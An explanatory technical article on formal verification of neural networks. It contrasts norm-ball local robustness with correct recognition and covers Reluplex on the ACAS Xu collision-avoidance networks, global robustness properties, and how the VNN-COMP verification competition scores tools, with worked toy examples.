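# Norm-ball robustness as a substitute specification for correct image recognition

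## What a norm-ball proof says, and what correct perception would require

An image-recognition network is a computer program that takes a digital image and returns a label, such as "stop sign" or "handwritten seven". Engineers train it on many labelled images instead of writing its rules by hand. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs mostly match the labels. Engineers then test the network on labelled images from outside the training set and count the mistakes. The resulting error rate estimates how often the network mislabels images of the same sort, but it does not guarantee a correct label for any particular image outside the test.

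In formal verification, a branch of computer science, researchers prove mathematically that a program behaves as intended on every input of a stated kind, including inputs nobody has tried. Every such proof needs a specification, a precise statement of which inputs are covered and what the output must be for all of them. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes, for example, Alan Turing's 1949 proof that a small program computes the factorial of its input, a task with a short, exact mathematical definition. People train networks to recognise cats because nobody can write down such a definition for "image of a cat", so researchers cannot use the obvious specification, that the network recognises cats correctly.

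For image networks, researchers nearly always prove local robustness in place of correct recognition. They take one image from a dataset, consider every image within a small numerical distance of it, and show that the network classifies them all the same way.

### Images, scores and distances

Each image in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, is a grayscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, stored as a list of 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A colour image has three numbers per pixel. A classifier is a function that turns such a list into one score for each possible label, so ten scores for digits. Its output is the label with the highest score.

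Once images are lists of numbers, there are several ways to measure how far apart two of them are. The L-infinity distance is the largest difference at any single pixel. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences at each pixel. The L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ, regardless of how much.

These measures can rank the same changes differently. Turning one black pixel of an MNIST image white moves the image a distance of 1 under all three. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 moves it only 0.1 in L-infinity distance, but 2.8 in L2 and 784 in L0.

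A norm ball is the set of all images within a chosen distance of a given image. That distance is the radius, written ε (epsilon). On the L-infinity measure, a ball of radius 0.1 contains every image whose pixels each lie within 0.1 of the original's. A ball of radius 1 contains every possible image, including all-black and all-white ones, so the choice of radius matters a great deal. On the L0 measure, the radius is the number of pixels that may change. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) uses balls in which up to five pixels of an MNIST image may take any value. There are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose the five pixels, so the images can't be checked one at a time, and a proof is useful because it covers them all.

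### Two properties that look alike

Write f(x) for the label that the network gives to image x. The network is locally robust at x, with radius ε, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ within distance ε of x.

Now write t(x) for the right label of x. This function t is the true labelling, in practice what careful human observers would answer. Write D for the operating domain: the conditions, and so the images, that the system is meant to handle in use. The network is correct if

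f(x) = t(x) for every image x in D.

The first line compares the network only with itself, so the true labelling does not appear in it. The second line has no centre image or radius, and it covers any image the camera may deliver in service, whether or not a dataset contains anything similar.

Much of the interest in the first property comes from adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered version. Local robustness at a correctly labelled image rules out such alterations up to size ε.

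Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted definitions of adversarial robustness by what they compare with f(x′), the network's answer at the changed image. Some use f(x), the network's answer at the original, which gives local robustness. Others use t(x), the true label of the original. A third group uses t(x′), the true label of the changed image, and only this comparison guarantees that whatever it flags is a mistake. The three definitions agree when the network is right about the original and the true label stays the same nearby, but not in general.

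*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives the practical reason for comparing the network's answer with t(x) rather than t(x′): the dataset supplies the label of the original image, but nobody has labelled the changed ones. One could use a second network to measure how similar in meaning the changed image is to the original, and expect the label to carry over when the two are similar enough. But *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) points out that an attacker could fool both networks at once, and that the proof would depend on a second network whose workings are opaque and probably unreliable.

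Norm-ball robustness is a convenient specification, but a perfect classifier can fail it. Gourdeau and colleagues show this with parity functions. Suppose that every pixel is either black or white and that the right label is "odd" or "even" according to the number of white pixels. Flipping any one pixel changes the right label, so a classifier that is always correct is not robust to a one-pixel change on any image. The labels of handwritten digits are much less sensitive to single pixels, but the logical point still applies.

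### A classifier with two pixels

A toy classifier takes images with two pixels, a and b, each between 0 and 1. Its "yes" score is 3a and its "no" score is b + 0.5, so it outputs "yes" when the margin, 3a − b − 0.5, is positive. At the image (0.6, 0.2), the margin is 1.8 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.1, so the output is "yes".

If each pixel may move by at most ε, the margin falls most when a drops by ε and b rises by ε. The first change lowers the margin by 3ε and the second by ε, so the margin cannot fall below 1.1 − 4ε. It stays positive, and the answer stays the same, as long as ε is less than 1.1/4 = 0.275. (At exactly 0.275, the worst corner of the ball, (0.325, 0.475), has margin zero.) This is a complete proof of local robustness for every L-infinity radius below 0.275. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) proves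 the general rule for linear classifiers, which is to divide the margin by the sum of the absolute values of the weights. For L2, the divisor is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which gives a radius of about 0.35 here. Under L0, the classifier is not robust even to one changed pixel, since setting a to 0 brings the margin down to −0.7.

The argument so far does not depend on the right answer. Suppose the right answer is "yes" exactly when a exceeds 0.5, whatever the value of b. The image (0.4, 0.2) lies at distance 0.2 from (0.6, 0.2), well inside the region where the classifier is proven robust. Its margin is 0.5, so the classifier answers "yes", but the right answer is "no". If the ball has radius 0.25, the classifier is wrong on the 30 per cent of its images with a at or below 0.5.

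A classifier that is always correct would switch its answer at a = 0.5, so it would fail the robustness test at this image and radius. Any classifier that passes must be wrong somewhere in the ball, because it gives the same answer throughout, even though the correct answer changes there.

Correctness also depends on the operating domain, unlike robustness at one image. If the domain is every two-pixel image, the classifier is wrong on one sixth of it. If b always equals 1 in service, the classifier's rule reduces to "yes when 3a exceeds 1.5", which is the true rule, so it makes no mistakes.

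### Verifiers, certificates and certified accuracy

Real networks have too many layers for a one-line proof, so researchers search for proofs with a program called a verifier. It takes a network and a specification and returns a proof, a counterexample (an input that meets the conditions but gets a forbidden output), or "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of something false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample. A certificate is a proof that local robustness holds at a given image and radius.

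The simplest verifiers work with ranges. In a ball of radius 0.2 around (0.6, 0.2), pixel a lies between 0.4 and 0.8 and pixel b between 0 and 0.4. The "yes" score 3a then lies between 1.2 and 2.4, and the "no" score b + 0.5 between 0.5 and 0.9. The lowest possible "yes" score is higher than the highest possible "no" score, which proves that the answer is "yes" everywhere in the ball.

The same classifier can be written with a "yes" score of 4a and a "no" score of a + b + 0.5. The difference is still 3a − b − 0.5, so every image gets the same answer as before. But the "yes" score now ranges from 1.6 to 3.2 and the "no" score from 0.9 to 1.7. These ranges overlap, so the verifier returns "unknown" even though the property is true. This happens because the calculation uses a = 0.4 for the lowest "yes" score and a = 0.8 for the highest "no" score, although a has only one value in any image.

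One solution is to split the ball in two at a = 0.6 and check each half separately. In the lower half, "yes" is at least 1.6 and "no" is at most 1.5. In the upper half, "yes" is at least 2.4 and "no" is at most 1.7, so both halves pass. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes how complete verifiers apply this idea, called branch and bound, repeatedly. The number of pieces can grow very quickly. Exact verification is NP-hard, meaning that all known methods take extremely long in the worst cases, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports that hard properties often can't be verified within a reasonable computing budget. An "unknown" result is therefore not evidence that a counterexample exists.

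Counterexamples are easier to trust than proofs because anyone can run the network on the input and check the label. But proofs usually treat numbers as exact, whereas computers round them, so an image very close to the point where the label changes may get different labels from different software. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) use one fixed software version to judge counterexamples, and concede that this rule does not completely remove the problem for borderline cases.

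Researchers summarize a network by its certified accuracy, the share of test images that it classifies correctly and that have a certificate at the stated radius. Four test images for the two-pixel classifier illustrate the calculation at radius 0.12.

| Image (a, b) | Margin | Network's answer | Right answer | Robust for radii below | Counts at 0.12? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.2) | 1.1 | yes | yes | 0.275 | yes |
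| (0.4, 0.2) | 0.5 | yes | no | 0.125 | no, wrong answer |
| (0.55, 0.9) | 0.25 | yes | yes | 0.0625 | no, not robust |
| (0.1, 0.5) | −0.7 | no | no | 0.175 | yes |

Ordinary accuracy is 75 per cent and certified accuracy 50 per cent. The second image has a valid certificate for a wrong answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, and that a network that is confidently wrong at an image stays confidently wrong all around it. Certified accuracy excludes such images, but it counts the first image in full even though the classifier is wrong on a twelfth of the ball around it, where a is 0.5 or less.

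Mangal and colleagues, who defend norm-ball certification, prove that certificates do imply something about correctness if the true label is constant in the ε-ball around every image that can occur before a change. The network's accuracy under any change of size up to ε is then at least its certified accuracy. They consider the assumption mild, and it is hard to dispute for changes too small for a person to notice. It becomes less safe as the radius grows, and in the two-pixel world it fails at every radius, because images with different labels can be arbitrarily close together. Even where the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only images within ε of the kind that the test set samples.

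Local robustness and correctness can come apart in four ways:

1. The network gets the centre image wrong, and the certificate extends the error to the whole ball.
2. The true label changes somewhere inside the ball, so that a constant answer must be wrong on part of it.
3. The image that the camera delivers lies outside every ball that anyone has certified.
4. The change that matters in use, such as a tilt of the camera, alters many pixels by large amounts while the right label stays the same, so that no small ball contains it.

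## Aircraft collision avoidance, 2017: why verifiers turned to robustness

One of the clearest arguments for proving local robustness came from work on networks that don't take images as input. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a verifier of the same name and tested it on the networks in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing. The researchers could specify correct behaviour for these networks, and they proved that the networks met much of that specification. Nobody had such a specification for neural networks in general, so they suggested proving robustness instead.

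### Ten properties of a collision-avoidance system

ACAS Xu uses seven inputs: the distance to an intruding aircraft, the angle to it, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the system's previous advice. It recommends either "clear of conflict" (carry on) or a turn to the left or right, which can be weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second). The system scores these five options and chooses the one with the lowest score, whereas the image classifiers above choose the highest.

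Engineers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised doubts about whether certified aircraft hardware could hold it. They then trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until loss of separation (nine values), and takes the five remaining variables as inputs. Each has 300 rectified linear units (ReLUs) in total, arranged in six layers. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

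Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But a network also gives advice for every input between the simulated ones, and no number of simulations can show that all of that advice is right. Katz and colleagues therefore checked ten properties, each of which specified ranges for the inputs and a condition on the scores.

Property 3 requires that "clear of conflict" not get the best score when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of dead ahead, and on a heading at least 3.10 radians (nearly a half-turn) from the aircraft's own. The aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more, so they are less than a second apart. Reluplex proved the property for all 42 networks the researchers tested it on, in a total of just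 under eight hours.

Property 8 concerns one network, used when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left". If the intruder is behind and flying in nearly the same direction, the network must either repeat "weak left" or output "clear of conflict". After about eleven hours, Reluplex found an input for which it does neither. The network disagreed with the lookup table on that input, which confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulations, and the researchers planned to retrain it.

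Property 2 went wrong in a different way. It says that when the intruder is about 56,000 feet away or more and much slower, "clear of conflict" must never get the worst score. The property failed on 35 of 36 networks because they strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable. So people can get a hand-written specification wrong too, but they could notice the mistake here because the counterexample consisted of distances, angles and speeds that an engineer can picture.

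Of the remaining properties, Reluplex proved five on every network tested and another on 41 of 45 networks. It timed out on property 7, which covers almost the whole input space of the network it was tested on.

According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025), the properties came from the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software. (Katz is a co-author of the paper, which gives the number of properties as nine rather than ten.) Every input was a physical quantity with a unit, which let the engineers translate "straight ahead" into a range of angles. They also had the lookup table, which independently specified what the networks should output. ACAS Xu is the oldest benchmark in the field, and the annual verification competition has used it.

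### Why nobody can do the same with pixels

Suppose the aircraft had a camera instead, and an engineer wanted to require that the network never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead. The condition on the output is as easy to write as before, but the condition on the input would have to pick out every list of pixel values that shows an aircraft straight ahead, and no pixel measures whether one is there. A pixel may be bright because of a wing, a cloud or glare on the lens. The same aircraft covers different pixels at different distances, and its colours change with the light. Ranges of pixel values wide enough to include all those pictures would also include pictures of empty sky.

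Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues wrote in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) that the main difficulty with image classifiers is that they have no "formal specification in the usual sense". Ideally, they wrote, a classifier should give the true labels, meaning those a human would assign.

The set of images to be covered is just as hard to define. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that a specification should cover the inputs a network will meet in operation, but that these inputs usually have no precise definition. The usual workaround is to take a small region, a norm ball, around each image in a dataset and use these regions together as an approximation of the operating domain.

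### From an observation about images to a definition

The idea that small changes should not matter predates the verifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described it as an assumption people made about vision: a change too small to see does not normally change what an image shows, so a good network should keep its answer. They tested this by searching for the smallest change, in L2 distance, that would make the network give an image a chosen wrong label. The exact search was too hard, so they used an approximate one and found a nearly indistinguishable adversarial example for every image they tried.

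In their digit experiments, random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified. Adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero. Random testing near an image can thus miss errors that a deliberate search finds, which is a good reason to want a proof that covers the whole neighbourhood.

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, turned the observation into a measurement. Researchers had been training networks on the adversarial examples found by one search method and then using the same method to test whether the networks had improved. Bastani and colleagues found that a network could look more robust by this test and no better by another. They wanted a measure that did not depend on the attack, and defined the pointwise robustness of a network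 f at an image x as

ρ(f, x) = the smallest ε at which f stops being locally robust at x, in L-infinity distance.

They built two statistics on it. Adversarial frequency is the share of images for which ρ is at most a chosen ε. Adversarial severity is the average ρ among those images, and a smaller average is worse because the adversarial examples are closer. Only one of the four two-pixel images in the table above has a ρ below 0.12, so at that radius the frequency is 25 per cent and the severity is 0.0625. This calculation counts the misclassified image as robust.

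In their experiments, Bastani and colleagues set ε to 20 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, or about 0.08 on a scale of 0 to 1, because they wanted changes too small to affect how a human would classify the image. Computing ρ exactly was intractable, so they searched only the region around each image in which the network behaves as a linear function. Any adversarial example they found was real, but a closer one could lie outside that region, so the method gave estimates rather than proofs.

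Huang and colleagues wanted to guarantee that a network's decision on a given image is safe. They assumed that the image is surrounded by a region in which a human would assign every image the same class. Mangal and colleagues later relied on the same assumption. Huang and colleagues called the decision safe if the network's answer does not change anywhere in that region, which the user has to supply. They wanted to cover scratches and changes in camera angle and lighting, but for simplicity they defined the region by distance from the image.

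Their tool, DLV, replaced the infinite region with a finite set of steps and searched it layer by layer. On an MNIST network with about 600,000 parameters, it found a change of class for most images when allowed to alter up to 100 of the 21,632 values in the first hidden layer. With a limit of 40, it could check whole regions and report some decisions safe. On VGG16, a network with 138 million parameters, it changed the classification of a street sign to "bird house" by altering 0.2 per cent of the values in one layer. It found no such error for another sign.

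The two groups disagreed about which approach was sounder. Katz and colleagues objected that a "safe" result from DLV holds only if the finite set of points represents the infinite region, whereas Reluplex also covers everything between the points. Huang and colleagues replied that digital images have discrete pixel values, and that a method demonstrated on 300 ReLU units might never scale to practical networks, since their own MNIST network had 630,016. Both objections were reasonable, and the groups still tested the same property, which was whether the answer stays the same near a given input.

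### A property for every network

Later in 2017, the Reluplex team made a general argument for robustness in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). They observed that a key challenge in verifying any software is obtaining a specification. Engineers can write properties by hand for each system, as with ACAS Xu, or look for properties that are desirable in every network. The team argued that robustness is one of these general properties. Engineers train a network on finitely many examples and want it to behave well on other inputs, so small changes to its input should not cause big jumps in its output.

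This is a reasonable argument for wanting robustness but a weaker one for treating it as the specification, because a network can respond smoothly and still be wrong. Robustness is attractive in practice because a researcher needs only a network, some inputs and a radius, and no expert on aircraft or road signs.

Katz and colleagues compared three definitions. To state them, write s_ℓ(x) for the score of label ℓ at input x, which they call the network's confidence in that label. Let β be the largest acceptable change in a score. (They write δ for the radius and ε for what is β here.)

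The first is local robustness at x, as defined above.

Global robustness over a region R of inputs compares scores at pairs of inputs:

|s_ℓ(x₁) − s_ℓ(x₂)| < β for every label ℓ and all x₁, x₂ in R within distance ε of each other.

Local robustness with confidence bounds also compares scores, but keeps one input fixed:

|s_ℓ(x′) − s_ℓ(x)| < β for every label ℓ and every x′ within distance ε of x.

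They admitted two drawbacks of plain local robustness. First, it applies to individual points in an infinite space, and a proof at one point need not hold at any other. Sampling points at random from a distribution that resembles the real inputs only partly helps. Second, someone has to choose a radius for each point. A point deep inside the region of one label should have a large radius, while a tiny one may be enough near the boundary between two labels. Reluplex can find the largest radius at which a network is robust by trying successive values, but it cannot determine how large the radius should be. That would require knowing where the correct label changes, and verifiers turned to robustness because they lacked that information.

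Global robustness removes the first drawback by covering a whole region, and eases the second by using one ε and one β throughout. It has to compare scores instead of labels because, as Boetius and Leue (2023) explain in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, requiring every two nearby inputs to have the same label would force the network to give every input the same label. Any MNIST image can be turned into any other in ten steps that change each pixel by at most 0.1. If the label can't change at any step, a 3 and an 8 must get the same label. A bound on scores allows the scores to change gradually over these steps, so the label can change along the way.

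But global robustness does not involve the true labelling either. In the two-pixel classifier, with scores 3a and b + 0.5, moving each pixel by at most 0.1 changes the scores by at most 0.3 and 0.1. The classifier is therefore globally robust over all two-pixel images for any β above 0.3, but it mislabels one sixth of them.

Katz and colleagues recommended the local version with confidence bounds for the time being. It suits points near a boundary because it allows the label to change as long as no score changes by β or more. It therefore does not always guarantee a constant label. To guarantee one, the highest score at x must exceed every other score by at least 2β, since the highest may fall by almost β while another rises by almost β. They left open how to choose the points, the radius and the bound.

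### Case-splitting, and why small balls are cheaper

Verifiers preferred a local definition mainly because checking it took less computation. A ReLU unit is either active, when it passes its sum on unchanged, or inactive, when it outputs 0. Fixing the state of every unit makes the whole network a linear function, and standard software solves linear problems quickly. The obvious method, called case-splitting, is to solve a linear problem for each combination of states. With n units there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network.

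Reluplex puts off the splitting for as long as it can. To prove local robustness, it searches the ball for a counterexample:

1. It ignores the ReLU rule and looks for a solution to the linear part of the problem, using the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems.
2. It checks the solution for units whose output does not match their input under the ReLU rule, and repairs them one at a time.
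3. If the same unit has needed repair five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit active and one with it inactive.
4. Along the way it works out ranges for the units' values. A unit whose sum can only be positive, or only negative, needs no split.

If no case has a solution, there is no counterexample, and the network is robust at that point. On ACAS Xu, splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle all the others. (Reluplex did its arithmetic with rounded numbers for speed, and Katz and colleagues conceded that their checks on the rounding error did not amount to a guarantee of soundness.)

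A small ball helps so much because it narrows the ranges. For example, a unit might compute 2a − b − 0.3 from two pixels, a and b. At the image (0.6, 0.2) the sum is 0.7. Within an L-infinity ball of radius 0.1 it can change by at most 0.3, so it stays between 0.4 and 1.0 and the unit is always active. Over all two-pixel images the sum runs from −1.3 to 1.7, and the verifier may have to consider both the active and inactive states.

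In the *Reluplex* experiments on a real network, the time needed to prove local robustness at one of five test points rose from 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 to 221 seconds for 0.025, 1,331 for 0.05, 4,344 for 0.075 and 14,560 for 0.1. Increasing the radius tenfold made the proof take more than two thousand times as long.

Global robustness is harder to verify than local robustness, partly because the region is larger, so fewer units have a fixed state. To check local robustness, the verifier can run the network once to get the answer at the centre, then search for a single input whose answer differs from it. In the global case neither input is fixed, and a counterexample is a pair of inputs whose scores differ too much. The verifier therefore needs two copies of the network, with 600 ReLU units instead of 300. In 2017 Reluplex could prove local robustness for networks with several hundred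 units, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen.

### Five points

Katz and colleagues tried their recommended definition on one ACAS Xu network, at five arbitrarily chosen points, with a radius of 0.018 and three values of β. Each cell gives the result, then the time in seconds on one machine and on five machines in parallel.

| Point | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 | β = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
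| 1 | not robust; 5 / 5 | not robust; 7,548 / 785 | robust; 38,161 / 9,145 |
| 2 | robust; 1,272 / 277 | robust; 989 / 248 | robust; 747 / 191 |
| 3 | robust; 460 / 103 | robust; 480 / 134 | robust; 400 / 93 |
| 4 | not robust; 17 / 17 | robust; 774 / 249 | robust; 512 / 132 |
| 5 | robust; 1,479 / 333 | robust; 1,115 / 259 | robust; 934 / 230 |

Most of the proofs took between 7 and 25 minutes on one machine, but the one at point 1 took more than ten and a half hours. It used the same network, radius and bound as the proofs for the other points in that column, so it is hard to predict how long a proof will take.

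The experiment demonstrated feasibility, but it covered only five points and so gives little evidence of how the network behaves elsewhere. The radius is also harder to interpret than the ranges in the hand-written properties. A single number limits the changes in distance, angle and speed together, so it does not correspond to any particular situation in the air. A common radius is more natural for pixels, which all measure the same kind of thing, but it still does not describe anything that happens in front of a camera.

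### What became of global specifications

Only a minority of researchers kept working on the global definition. Boetius and Leue complained in 2023 that verification still dealt almost exclusively with small regions around known inputs, although a network in use will very likely receive inputs far from all of them. They showed how to express global robustness in a form that existing verifiers can process. In their encoding, a small hand-built network generates pairs of nearby inputs, two copies of the network under test process them, and another hand-built network compares the results.

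Other researchers changed the property. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) requires robustness only at inputs where the network's confidence exceeds a threshold, and every input near one of these must get the same label as it. This avoids forcing all inputs to share one label, since low-confidence inputs can separate a region of 3s from a region of 8s. A network that is never confident passes automatically, but the paper argues that nobody would want such a network. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) applies a similar definition to networks designed to be easier to verify. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) replaces full proof with an estimate, based on random samples, of how often robustness fails, and gives a statistical guarantee on that estimate.

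Scale has been the main obstacle. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earlier verifier for the confidence-based property handled networks with 15 ReLU units. The paper's own tool analyzes both copies of the network together and tracks the difference between them, which gives tighter ranges than analyzing the copies separately. It handles up to 500 units in a wide network, or six layers of 50, and up to 561 inputs, fewer than the 784 in an MNIST digit.

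They also weakened the property, because even networks that seemed secure were failing it. Their version requires two nearby inputs to get the same label only if the network has high confidence in both labels. An image labeled 3 with high confidence may therefore lie right next to one labeled 8 with low confidence. That is acceptable if a person reviews the low-confidence cases, but less so if the system acts on every label.

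Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, returned to a bound on the change in score, close to the 2017 definition. Their method splits cases by which of two copies of the network gives a unit the larger value. On 817 problems covering ACAS Xu, digits, small colour photographs and traffic signs, it solved more than the methods they compared it with. It is sound but not complete. Fukuda and colleagues still describe the area as much underexplored compared with local robustness.

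The field's tools are also better suited to the local property. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the standard language for writing verification problems can refer to only one network at a time. A researcher who wants to compare two runs of a network therefore needs special tooling just to state the problem.

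## The verification competition, 2020 to 2026: how the property became the standard test

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) explains why the field needed a competition. Dozens of papers on verification come out every year, and many introduce a new method together with new test problems. Authors may tune their own method to those problems more carefully than they tune competing methods, so the papers are a poor guide to which tool is best.

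The first competition had eight teams and five sets of problems. Each team used its own computers, and there was no winner. Since 2021 the organisers have run all the tools themselves, on rented machines of roughly equal cost. Thirteen tools took part in 2026. Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021), in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, wrote that the goal was to compare methods objectively "in terms of scalability and speed", and Ladner and colleagues use the same words for 2026. The competition therefore ranks verifiers and uses the networks only as test problems.

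Brix and colleagues call robustness to L-infinity changes a "particularly popular" property, and it suits the competition's rules. In 2022 the organisers began to require randomly generated instances, so that teams could not tune their tools to the exact problems in the final test. Norm-ball instances are easy to generate this way, because a short program can pick another image from the dataset.

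### Instances and points

An instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. For example, a tool may have to decide within a few minutes whether a digit classifier is locally robust at one MNIST image with a given radius. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as the same classifier with 100 different images. The 2026 competition had 30 benchmarks and 3,618 instances.

A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample and nothing for running out of time. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer, so guessing raises its expected score only if more than 15 in 16 of its guesses are right. NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, gave 963 correct answers on a sentence-classification benchmark and 86 that the organisers rejected. It earned 9,630 points and lost 12,900, so its score for the benchmark was zero. The organisers rescale the points so that the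 best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which gives all benchmarks equal weight.

Nobody knows the right answer to most instances in advance. When tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the proposed counterexample. If it is valid, the tools that reported a proof lose points. Otherwise, the tool that supplied it loses points. Rounding can make even this check unreliable. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found counterexamples that worked on one machine and failed on another, and published two rankings, one strict and one with a small tolerance. In 2026 a counterexample that worked only within a tolerance earned points but no longer counted as evidence against another tool's proof.

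If no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof earns full points. Brix and colleagues point out that on a benchmark with no counterexamples, a program could immediately report a proof for every instance, and nobody could show that the program was unsound.

### What the specification language can express

Tools read specifications in a common language called VNN-LIB. Each file describes what would count as a counterexample. For local robustness, it gives lower and upper limits for every pixel and requires some other label to score at least as high as the right one. A tool proves the property by showing that no input fits the description.

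Version 1.0 could set limits on individual inputs but could not state linear relations between them, so the sets of images it could describe were boxes, such as L-infinity balls, or combinations of boxes. The language also had no sines or cosines, so a benchmark on electricity grids had to include the physical constraints in the network itself. Version 1.0 also had the one-network limit that Cordeiro and colleagues complained about.

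Version 2.0, released in 2026, removes these limits. It has a formal grammar, allows linear and nonlinear arithmetic, and lets a specification refer to several networks. Every benchmark in the main track had a version in the new language, and four others existed only in that language, including two built on the ACAS Xu networks. The new language should make global robustness easier to state, but correct recognition remains as hard to specify as before.

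### Bound propagation and branch and bound

The best tools in 2026 combined two techniques, bound propagation and branch and bound. A network with two pixels, a and b, and two ReLU units is enough to show both:

p = ReLU(a − b)

q = ReLU(a + b − 1)

The "no" score is p + q and the "yes" score is always 0.25, so the network answers "yes" whenever p + q is below 0.25. At the image (0.5, 0.5), both units output 0 and the answer is "yes". The task is to prove local robustness there with an L-infinity radius of 0.1, meaning that the answer stays "yes" whenever both pixels are between 0.4 and 0.6.

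Many tools start with an attack, because a counterexample would disprove the property with little computation. The usual attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly changes the pixels a little in the direction that most reduces the right label's lead, and moves the image back into the ball whenever it leaves. Here it finds no counterexample, because p + q never exceeds 0.2 in the ball.

The tool then tries to prove the property. With simple ranges, a − b lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so p is at most 0.2. The range for a + b − 1 is the same, so q is also at most 0.2. The total could then be as high as 0.4, which is more than 0.25, so this method fails. As in the earlier example, it does not account for b having only one value in any image.

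Linear bound propagation avoids some of this by keeping the pixels in the formula. It replaces each ReLU with a straight line that is never below it. For a sum s between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(s) is at most 0.5s + 0.1. This gives

p ≤ 0.5(a − b) + 0.1

q ≤ 0.5(a + b − 1) + 0.1

p + q ≤ a − 0.3 ≤ 0.3

The b terms cancel when the two lines are added, which brings the bound down from 0.4 to 0.3. That is still above 0.25.

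The line is loose because it has to cover both the active and the inactive state of a unit. Branch and bound considers the states separately, but only where the bound is not yet good enough:

1. If p's unit is inactive, p is 0 and q is at most 0.2. The total is below 0.25, so this case is finished.
2. If p's unit is active, p equals a − b exactly. With the line for q, the total could still reach 0.3, so the tool splits this case on q's unit.
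3. If p's unit is active and q's is inactive, the total is a − b, which is at most 0.2.
4. If both are active, the total is (a − b) + (a + b − 1) = 2a − 1, which is also at most 0.2.

Cases 1, 3 and 4 cover the whole ball, so the property holds. The tool skipped one of the four possible combinations here, but in a large network it has to skip nearly all of them.

Reluplex also split on units, but it solved a linear program for each case. Propagating lines takes only multiplication and addition, which a graphics processor can do for many cases at once. α,β-CROWN, the winner in 2026, uses this idea. A ReLU also needs a line below it, whose slope can vary, and the α part of the method adjusts these slopes to get the tightest bound. The β part accounts for the conditions each split adds, such as a ≥ b in case 2, which the calculation above ignored. According to Brix and colleagues, the top two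 tools in 2021 and the top three in 2022 already used branch and bound.

### What the image benchmarks ask

Ladner and colleagues describe twelve benchmarks that consist entirely of image tasks. Six use plain L-infinity balls around dataset images, and two others, VGGNet16 and YOLO, are variations on the same idea. In VGGNet16, anything from one pixel to all 150,528 inputs may change. In YOLO, an object detection benchmark, at least one of the network's boxes must still identify the object after a small change to the pixels. Of the remaining four, MetaRoom derives its pixel ranges from tiny camera movements, and the cGAN, distribution-shift and LinearizeNN benchmarks include an image generator.

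The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on the eight benchmarks based on pixel changes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small colour photographs with 10 and 100 labels, and TinyImageNet has 200 labels.

| Benchmark | Images | Instances | Proved | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | CIFAR-10 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet | TinyImageNet | 200 | 139 | 38 |
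| Traffic signs | German road signs | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| CORA | digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10 | 180 | 25 | 127 |
| Challenging certified training | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | 60 | 27 | 11 |
| VGGNet16 | ImageNet photographs | 18 | 18 | 0 |
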